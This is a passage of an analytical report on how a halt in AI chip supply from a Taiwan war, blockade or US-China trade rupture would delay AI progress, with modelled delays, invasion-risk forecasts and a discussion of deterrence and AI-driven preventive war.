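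Cunningham and colleagues point out that this pattern may also exist because developers expected ever more compute and so looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, developers would have a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute, as Chinese companies already do under the export controls. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

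### AI that does AI research

AI might make up for some of the progress that new chips would have brought. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest research ideas, and better algorithms make those models more useful. If this feedback became strong enough, progress could accelerate without new hardware. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility from their forecast because, in their main model, researchers' work does not limit progress.

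AI companies report rapid changes in how much they use AI in their own work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, and OpenAI uses it in practically every part of the company. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

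These figures come from the companies themselves and mostly measure how much they use AI, which may differ from how much AI speeds up their discoveries. Independent evidence is less impressive. When METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of a small language model, the agents quickly found cheap improvements but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding more.

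In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI progress would accelerate without additional compute or staff if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive in 2026, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That would be about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated. If compute stopped growing in the near future, algorithmic progress would therefore probably slow gradually. But the productivity gain from each point seems to be rising, so a halt several years from now might have a different effect.

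Chan and colleagues are more open to a sudden acceleration. Their group includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know these systems well but also work for companies that sell them. They consider a future in which AI can do all AI research. OpenAI alone could then run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers on its existing chips. Progress would accelerate if this workforce grew faster than new ideas became harder to find. They express this as a ratio, r, which must be above 1.

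Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, AI would be improving ten times as fast after about 18 months, which would more than make up for any plausible loss of new chips. However, the uncertainty ranges for two of the three areas include values below 1, and the data come from years of rapid compute growth. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would probably be lower if compute stopped growing, because some past improvements depended on larger training runs.

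### Whether compute limits experiments

AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies buy much more compute per researcher when its relative price falls, compute and research labour are probably good substitutes.

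Whether researchers can make up for slower compute growth depends on what counts as an experiment. When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute equally, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.6, meaning researchers can readily replace compute. When they instead assumed that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models, the estimate fell to about zero, because large experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. On that assumption, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

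The data cannot show which assumption is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, although the two sources may define the categories differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model of how AI replaces human researchers, leaves a full account of compute's role to future research.

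Algorithmic progress could continue after compute stopped growing, even if the elasticity were zero. In that version of the model, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI model. That number would stay the same if neither the company's research compute nor its largest training run grew. The company could keep improving its algorithms, but it could not use a huge AI workforce to speed up the work. If it kept making its training runs bigger, progress would slow, because each large experiment would use more of a fixed supply of chips and the company could run fewer of them.

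### The delay from a two-year halt

To see how much these disagreements matter, suppose no new AI chips arrive for two years, none of the existing ones fail, and growth then resumes at the old rate of 2.5-fold a year. Suppose also that leading developers' compute for training and research grows in line with the world's total.

If progress is proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it stops for two years. Every later milestone arrives 24 months late.

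If algorithms instead keep improving threefold a year, effective compute still grows ninefold over the two-year halt. On the old trend, it would have grown 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3), or 56-fold in two years. Ninefold growth would have taken about 13 months on that trend, so AI progress is 11 months behind it when the halt ends.

In an intermediate case, algorithms keep improving after experimental compute stops growing, but more and more slowly. This follows from the equation underlying Whitfill and colleagues' formula. The formula itself assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to slower compute growth, which is a reasonable simplification for a gradual slowdown but not for a sudden halt. If experimental compute is constant and β is about 1, as the estimates used by Chan and colleagues suggest, algorithms improve by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage.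 Starting from a threefold yearly rate, they improve 3.2-fold over the two years instead of ninefold.

| What happens to algorithms during the halt | Delay after two years |
|---|---|
| They stop improving | 24 months |
| They improve more and more slowly, because experimental compute no longer grows | 17 months |
| They keep improving 1.5-fold a year | 17 months |
| They keep improving 3-fold a year | 11 months |
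| They keep improving 10-fold a year | 7 months |

To prevent any delay, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year without new chips. If they had been improving threefold a year, their progress would have to become nearly twice as fast just as the supply of compute stopped growing. That would require AI to speed up research considerably.

The difference between 11 and 24 months matters because models are improving quickly. If the time horizon kept doubling every three months, it would become 256 times as long in two years. With only 13 months' worth of progress, it would become about 20 times as long, and with no progress it would stay the same.

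*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a later period, after AI has automated machine-learning engineering. In its calibration, the pace of progress scales with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace. During a halt, compute stays constant, so progress continues at its existing pace but does not speed up as it would have with new chips. In this model, the same two-year halt delays progress by about seven months.

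That delay would keep growing after deliveries resumed, because developers would still have less compute for research than on the old trend. So would the 17-month delay in the case where algorithms improve more and more slowly. Both delays would eventually approach 24 months. If algorithms improved independently of compute, the delay would not keep growing, so how algorithms depend on compute matters even more in the long run than during the halt.

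AI progress would be very unlikely to stop during a two-year halt, because existing chips could still run experiments. But it would be surprising if algorithms kept improving at full speed, given how much compute developers use to find and test them. If the halt began soon, a reasonable estimate is that AI progress would be roughly one to one and a half years behind by the end of it. A much later halt might matter less if AI had taken over most of the research by then.

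### Effects of war that the models leave out

These calculations treat a halt as a shortage of chips in an otherwise normal AI industry. War could also change who controls the existing chips. The US government could pool them in one project, or require companies to lend capacity to the leading developer. At the end of 2025, the five largest AI developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. At the trend rate, compute takes about 16 months to grow that much. A pooled project could therefore make up for much of a halt, at least once, if the companies could combine their systems and stop serving many of their customers. If the armed forces requisitioned chips for other purposes instead, AI research would slow further.

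Secrecy could slow the spread of better algorithms. Researchers now learn from published papers and from colleagues who move between companies. If governments restricted both, several groups might use scarce compute to repeat each other's failed experiments. Secrecy would also make it harder for a lagging country to copy the leader's methods, so it could slow overall progress while preserving the leader's advantage.

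Companies could lose researchers as well as chips. Some researchers might leave the country, lose permission to work on sensitive projects, or move to military work. Chan and colleagues think AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers. A smaller loss could still slow progress if it included the few people who know how to run the largest training runs.

Governments might also give AI priority for money, electricity and staff. This would help most where chips were not the only constraint, such as when a company had accelerators but not enough power to run them. This priority could also steer developers towards cyber-attacks, intelligence analysis or weapons, where their models might improve quickly while general progress slowed.

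## How likely each scenario is

Most forecasts of the chance that China will invade Taiwan within ten years fall between 25 and 41 per cent. The forecasters consider a blockade more likely. Most of these forecasts date from 2025, though, and US intelligence agencies have since judged that China does not plan to invade in 2027. Comparable forecasts of a technology and trade rupture are hard to find, so past disputes and current politics are the best guides to its likelihood.

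### Forecasts of an invasion or blockade

The most widely answered question is on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and are scored for accuracy. A user called casens (2022) asked there, "Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?" Each deadline is apparently 1 January, since the site settled the 2025 part on 1 January 2025. Forecasters quote the criteria as requiring at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel on Taiwan, sent to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. A missile attack on chip plants would presumably not count.

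The table lists the Metaculus forecasts, including two related questions.

| Question | Date of forecast | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | Earlier in 2025 | Start of 2028 | 20% |
| Full-scale invasion | Earlier in 2025 | Start of 2030 | 30% |
| Full-scale invasion | Earlier in 2025 | Start of 2035 | 41% |
| Full-scale invasion | September 2025 | Start of 2028 | 15% |
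| Full-scale invasion | November 2025 | Start of 2028 | 10% |
| Full-scale blockade | November 2025 | Before 2030 | 40% |
| Full-scale blockade | November 2025 | Before 2035 | 70% |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan | November 2025 | Before 2030 | 13% |

Metaculus's forecast of the chance of an invasion by the start of 2028 fell from 20 per cent to 10 per cent during 2025. The shorter time left before the deadline explains at most about half of the fall, so forecasters must also have become less worried.

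The blockade forecast comes from only 90 people, compared with 886 for the invasion forecast. It may also include some invasions, because China would probably blockade Taiwan during an invasion. But forecasters might not count a coast guard quarantine as a "full-scale blockade", and a quarantine that stopped nearly all ships could still halt chip production.

Prediction markets have given higher probabilities. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, written before mid-2026, cites Manifold, where users betting play money put the chance of an invasion at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The essay's author thought 22 per cent was perhaps too high and bet against it. Metaculus forecasters gave about half that probability for almost the same deadline.

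In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger discuss a Metaculus forecast of 37 per cent over ten years. McGuire, who ranks among the site's best forecasters but claims no expertise on Taiwan, puts the chance at 25 per cent. He accepts many of the reasons for concern, including that China is building landing barges, stockpiling minerals and practising attacks on copies of Taiwanese sites, and that fewer Taiwanese than ever want to unify with the mainland.

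A wider regional war would probably require American involvement. Metaculus forecasters gave a 62 per cent chance that the United States would intervene if China invaded, and McGuire gave 50 per cent. McGuire's figures imply a 12.5 per cent chance of a war between the two countries over Taiwan within ten years (25 per cent of 50 per cent), while the Metaculus figures imply 23 per cent. A war that also damaged chip plants or data centres outside Taiwan is less likely, since the fighting could stay close to the island. McGuire estimates a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war if the United States did intervene.

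### From a yearly risk to a five-year one

These forecasts cover periods of different lengths, so comparing them means converting them to a common period. If the risk is the same every year:

chance over n years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ

If the chance of an invasion is 3 per cent each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.97⁵, or about 86 per cent. The five-year risk is therefore about 14 per cent.

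McGuire's 25 per cent over ten years is equivalent to just under 3 per cent a year. The November 2025 forecast on casens's question, 10 per cent over slightly more than two years, is equivalent to about 5 per cent a year.

The real risk probably varies from year to year. In the earlier 2025 forecasts it was about 6.5 per cent a year in 2028 and 2029, then 3.4 per cent a year until 2035. Forecasters evidently thought China had a limited time in which to attack. The usual reasons given are China's slowing economy and ageing population. McGuire adds that India may become a strong enough rival to make China more cautious.

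### Expert surveys

Experts on China have tended to see an invasion as less likely than a quarantine or blockade. CSIS and a Taiwanese military research institute surveyed 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts for a study published in January 2024. Lin, Hart and colleagues reported that most of the experts thought China could already carry out a quarantine or blockade, and that either was more likely than an invasion in the next five years. Only 26 per cent of the Americans and 17 per cent of the Taiwanese thought China could effectively launch an amphibious invasion within five years, according to Axios' *China is unable to invade Taiwan, most U.S. and Taiwanese experts say* (2024).

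The results of a newer survey sound far more alarming. In autumn 2025 the Atlantic Council questioned nearly 450 security experts and forecasters around the world, and 70 per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force by 2036, according to TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*. The share was 65 per cent a year earlier and 50 per cent the year before that.

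This figure is a share of respondents, not a probability. In the previous edition, the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035*, 65 per cent of respondents "somewhat or strongly agreed" that China would use force within a decade. A respondent could agree whether they thought the chance was 55 per cent or were certain. If 70 per cent of respondents put the chance at 60 per cent and the rest put it at 20 per cent, their average estimate would be 48 per cent. The rise over two years is more informative than the level, although different people may have answered each time. The rise also contrasts with the Metaculus forecasts, which fell during 2025.

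Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations saw at least a 50 per cent chance of a crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026, with or without fighting, according to CFR's *Five Takeaways*. But they gave 28 of the survey's 30 scenarios a chance that high, so their answers do little to distinguish Taiwan from other trouble spots.

### What US intelligence agencies concluded

For several years, American officials warned about 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by that year. An order to be ready is not a decision to attack, though many people took 2027 as the date of the invasion. At the end of 2025, the Pentagon still said China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning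 to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026).

In the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on 18 March, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), the agencies also wrote that Chinese officials know an amphibious invasion would be extremely difficult and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

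Intelligence agencies may have secret evidence about Chinese plans, which makes this judgement more valuable than an outside opinion. But it covers only a planned invasion in a single year, so it does not rule out a blockade or a crisis that escalates by accident. The agencies gave no probability. They expected Beijing to keep preparing for unification through measures short of war, which could include a quarantine.

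The public version did not explain the agencies' reasoning. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that it was published as President Trump was becoming more conciliatory towards China. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the public version seemed to play down Chinese military exercises, which one American commander had called rehearsals for an invasion. Politics may have influenced how the agencies presented their findings, but other evidence supports their conclusion. In January 2026 the Communist Party accused Zhang Youxia, China's highest-ranking general, of serious violations of discipline. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, argues that upheaval in the PLA has made an attack unlikely in 2027 and 2028, and perhaps for longer.

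The Asia Society expected all three governments to keep their basic policies on Taiwan in 2026. In early December that prediction still held.

### The truce and its next tests

Relations between Washington and Beijing are calmer than a year ago. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first two meetings produced a joint Board of Trade, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an extension of the October 2025 trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At the third, the leaders agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability".

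The United States and China have made less progress on Taiwan. China's Foreign Ministry said that Xi warned Trump in May that mishandling the issue could lead to clashes. In September, Xi asked the United States to openly oppose Taiwanese independence, according to NTV's *Trump ile Şi yeniden buluşacak* (2026). RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin* (2026) reports that, by China's account of the November meeting, Trump repeated the usual American wording that Washington "does not support" independence. The White House had not published its own account at the time.

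The truce held in November, even though China had threatened to retaliate for the remote-access rule. On 24 November, China instead extended its suspension of the ban on mineral exports. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives two likely reasons. Xi wants stable relations before the 2027 party congress, which will probably give him a fourth term, and Beijing trusts Trump more than it trusts the rest of his government. Trump had just helped bring back Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of chip sales to China, as chief executive of Nvidia after Huang resigned over a scandal.

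The next day, 25 November, the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on 14 economies. Most Chinese goods would face a 20 per cent tariff, which could rise to 40 per cent if talks failed, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026). The proposal is less hostile than it sounds, because it largely replaces tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February and exempts some goods in line with American commitments to China. As of 4 December, the tariffs had no starting date, according to Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026).

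Several decisions fall close together in the coming weeks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami |
| Early January 2027 | New Congress convenes, with Democrats in control of both chambers |
| 10 January | Trade truce expires |
| 25 January | Hearings begin on the proposed tariffs |
| 17 February | Overseas data centres need licences to keep providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

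Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). If he does, another extension of the truce seems likely, because both leaders have gained from their meetings and neither wants to be blamed for ending them.

Congress is a bigger threat to the truce. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and many of them want stricter chip controls. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit says such limits would probably cross "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more tit-for-tat measures from January, with China again restricting exports of rare earths.

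Trump must also decide whether to approve a $14 billion weapons sale to Taiwan. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute told Fakti that this was probably the most important issue to watch, and that an announcement might come after the G20 summit. Approving the sale would anger Chinese leaders. Refusing it might please them, but could also make them doubt that the United States would defend Taiwan.

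In 2025, the United States and China twice cut off important supplies to each other, in the spring and in the autumn, and reversed most of the measures within about three months. Another short technology and trade rupture in the next few years would therefore be unsurprising. A rupture lasting a year or more is less likely, because both economies suffered quickly and both leaders backed down. It would become more plausible if either country found other suppliers for what it now buys from the other.

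### Does AI make war more likely?

Many people believe that Chinese and American dependence on TSMC protects Taiwan, an idea Taiwanese commentators call the silicon shield. China would damage its own economy by attacking the source of many of its chips, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend the island.

The prospect of economic losses deters China from blockading Taiwan, but only to a limited extent. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would reduce China's GDP by 8.9 per cent in the first year, which gives Chinese leaders a strong reason for caution. But they might accept that loss in a crisis, and because export controls have already restricted China's access to TSMC's AI chips, China has less to lose if the supply of those chips is disrupted.

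Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks AI could make TSMC a target for China instead of a deterrent to attack. In *TSMC Risk*, he imagines that only the United States has AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military advantage. China's best strategy would then be to put TSMC out of operation, which it could do with missiles and without an invasion. Thompson would therefore let China buy Nvidia's chips and let companies such as Huawei order from TSMC, but ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs, so that China would need TSMC as much as the United States does.

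Thompson's argument has a timing problem. Destroying the fabs would stop the supply of new chips but leave American data centres running, so if the United States already had decisive AI, the attack would come too late to take it away. To prevent that advantage, China would have to strike before anyone knew whether AI would be decisive. His remedy of selling American chips to China also needs China's cooperation, and Beijing has blocked imports of the H200 to avoid depending on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes the sales because he thinks they would help China build the dangerous systems that Thompson is worried about.

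A general argument about preventive war is that a government that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. It may do so even if it would rather have peace, because a promise from the stronger side not to exploit its future power is hard to believe. Rapid AI progress could make the shift in power larger and faster than economic growth alone would.

The compute estimates give the United States between 11 and 16 times as much compute as China at the end of 2027 if there is no war, and seven or eight times as much if Taiwan's production had stopped a year earlier. China might therefore see that an attack could keep the American lead from growing, but an attack would not remove that lead and would also delay AI progress everywhere.

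Chinese leaders would have to be very confident about the future of AI to start a war to slow American progress in it. They would be accepting a high risk of military failure and a deep recession, while the military value of AI is still uncertain. Chinese models also trail American ones by only about half a year. The case for preventive war would be stronger if that gap grew quickly and Chinese leaders saw no other way to close it.

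Governments could also stop a rival by sabotaging its AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that they would do this if one country seemed close to dominating the world through AI. They could start with spying and covert cyber-attacks on training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The paper argues that this threat would deter every government from trying to race ahead. It calls the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and suggests that governments state clearly what would provoke sabotage and build large data centres away from cities.

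If sabotaging AI projects worked, it could make an attack on Taiwan less likely, because China could slow American AI without starting a war over the island. But governments would need to know how far their rivals had progressed, and AI development has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test. A developer could also spread its work over many sites or restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Sabotage might provoke a war, particularly if it damaged the power grid or killed people. A physical attack on data centres in the United States would be extremely dangerous for China. If Beijing came to see attacks on AI infrastructure as legitimate, the fabs in Taiwan would be the easiest large target to reach.

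Some critics of TSMC's expansion in Arizona argue that it weakens deterrence, because the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan once it could make its own chips. On current schedules, that effect could become important in the 2030s, but not before. Only one Arizona fab is in production, and many of its chips still need packaging in Taiwan. The United States also supported Taiwan for decades before the island made advanced chips.

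Production in Arizona could help prevent the kind of attack that Thompson fears, since China would gain less from destroying Taiwan's fabs if other fabs could replace them. But it may also reduce America's incentive to protect Taiwan's fabs, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

### Would a war or advanced AI come first?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China might attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes the technology very seriously. AI forecasters usually ignore this possibility. In the original *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, China considers an invasion or blockade only in response to the American lead in compute. Some of the forecasters behind it now expect superhuman AI later, in the 2030s, which leaves more time for a war to come first.

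A simple calculation shows how much the dates matter. It starts in December 2026 and assumes a yearly invasion risk of either 3 or 5 per cent, which roughly match McGuire's estimate and the last Metaculus forecast. The AI dates come from the forecasts by Chan and colleagues, the AI Futures Project and METR discussed earlier. For 2030 and 2032, the calculation uses the middle of the year.

| AI milestone | Forecast date | Chance that China invades first, at 3% a year | At 5% a year |
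|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes tasks that take people several months | Mid-2028 | 4% | 7% |
| AI replaces software engineers at the leading company | 2030 | 10% | 16% |
| AI does 99% of AI research and development | 2032 | 15% | 25% |

If these forecasts are roughly right, advanced AI is therefore more likely than not to arrive before an invasion. This has become more likely since the essay appeared, because AI models have improved faster than many forecasters expected and US intelligence agencies have become less worried about an invasion in 2027. But a chance of 10 to 25 per cent is still too large to leave out of a serious AI forecast.

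A blockade's place in the order is less certain. The Metaculus forecast of a 40 per cent chance before 2030 implies a yearly risk of about 12 per cent. At that rate, the chance of a blockade before mid-2030 would be around 35 per cent.

These calculations treat the two dates as independent, but they are not. A war would delay the AI milestones by cutting the supply of chips, and rapid AI progress could affect whether China attacked. The essay adds that leaders might first recognise the importance of AI during a war that began for other reasons. Data centres and fabs could then become targets, even if neither side had planned to attack them.

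### How far to trust the numbers

China has not invaded Taiwan since the two split in 1949, so forecasters have no past invasions from which to estimate the risk. One standard method, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of a first event next year as 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n years without one. After 77 years, that gives 1.3 per cent, or about 6 per cent over five years. This is probably too low, because for most of that time China lacked the ships and aircraft to try. Still, it suggests that an estimate of 5 per cent or more per year needs strong evidence that the situation has changed.

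A few years without an invasion of Taiwan do little to show which forecaster is right. If one puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, five years without an invasion favour the first by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. Forecasters on Metaculus can build a good record on events that happen often, but success in predicting elections or battles in Ukraine may not mean they can predict a decision made by a few people in Beijing.

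Long deadlines add to the problem, since nobody will be scored on the 2035 question for years. Some forecasts also come from small groups. Forecasters on one Metaculus question, *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, put the chance of an invasion at 41 per cent if China did not renounce force and 10 per cent if it did, but only 19 people had answered by June 2026. Kavanagh (2025), in *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?*, analysed a survey that asked experts about an invasion within five years, to which 51 of the 162 people contacted replied. People who reply to such surveys may be more worried, or more sceptical, than those who do not.

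The forecasts still give reason to doubt both that a war is inevitable this decade and that companies can treat the risk as negligible. But they are much too imprecise to distinguish a yearly risk of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent, a difference that would more than double the expected damage.

Forecasts for the next few months are more reliable than forecasts for the next ten years. China would need to gather ships, troops and supplies for a full invasion, and satellites would probably detect this weeks or months in advance. A quarantine could begin with much less warning, because China's coast guard already patrols near Taiwan and Beijing could announce new customs rules overnight.
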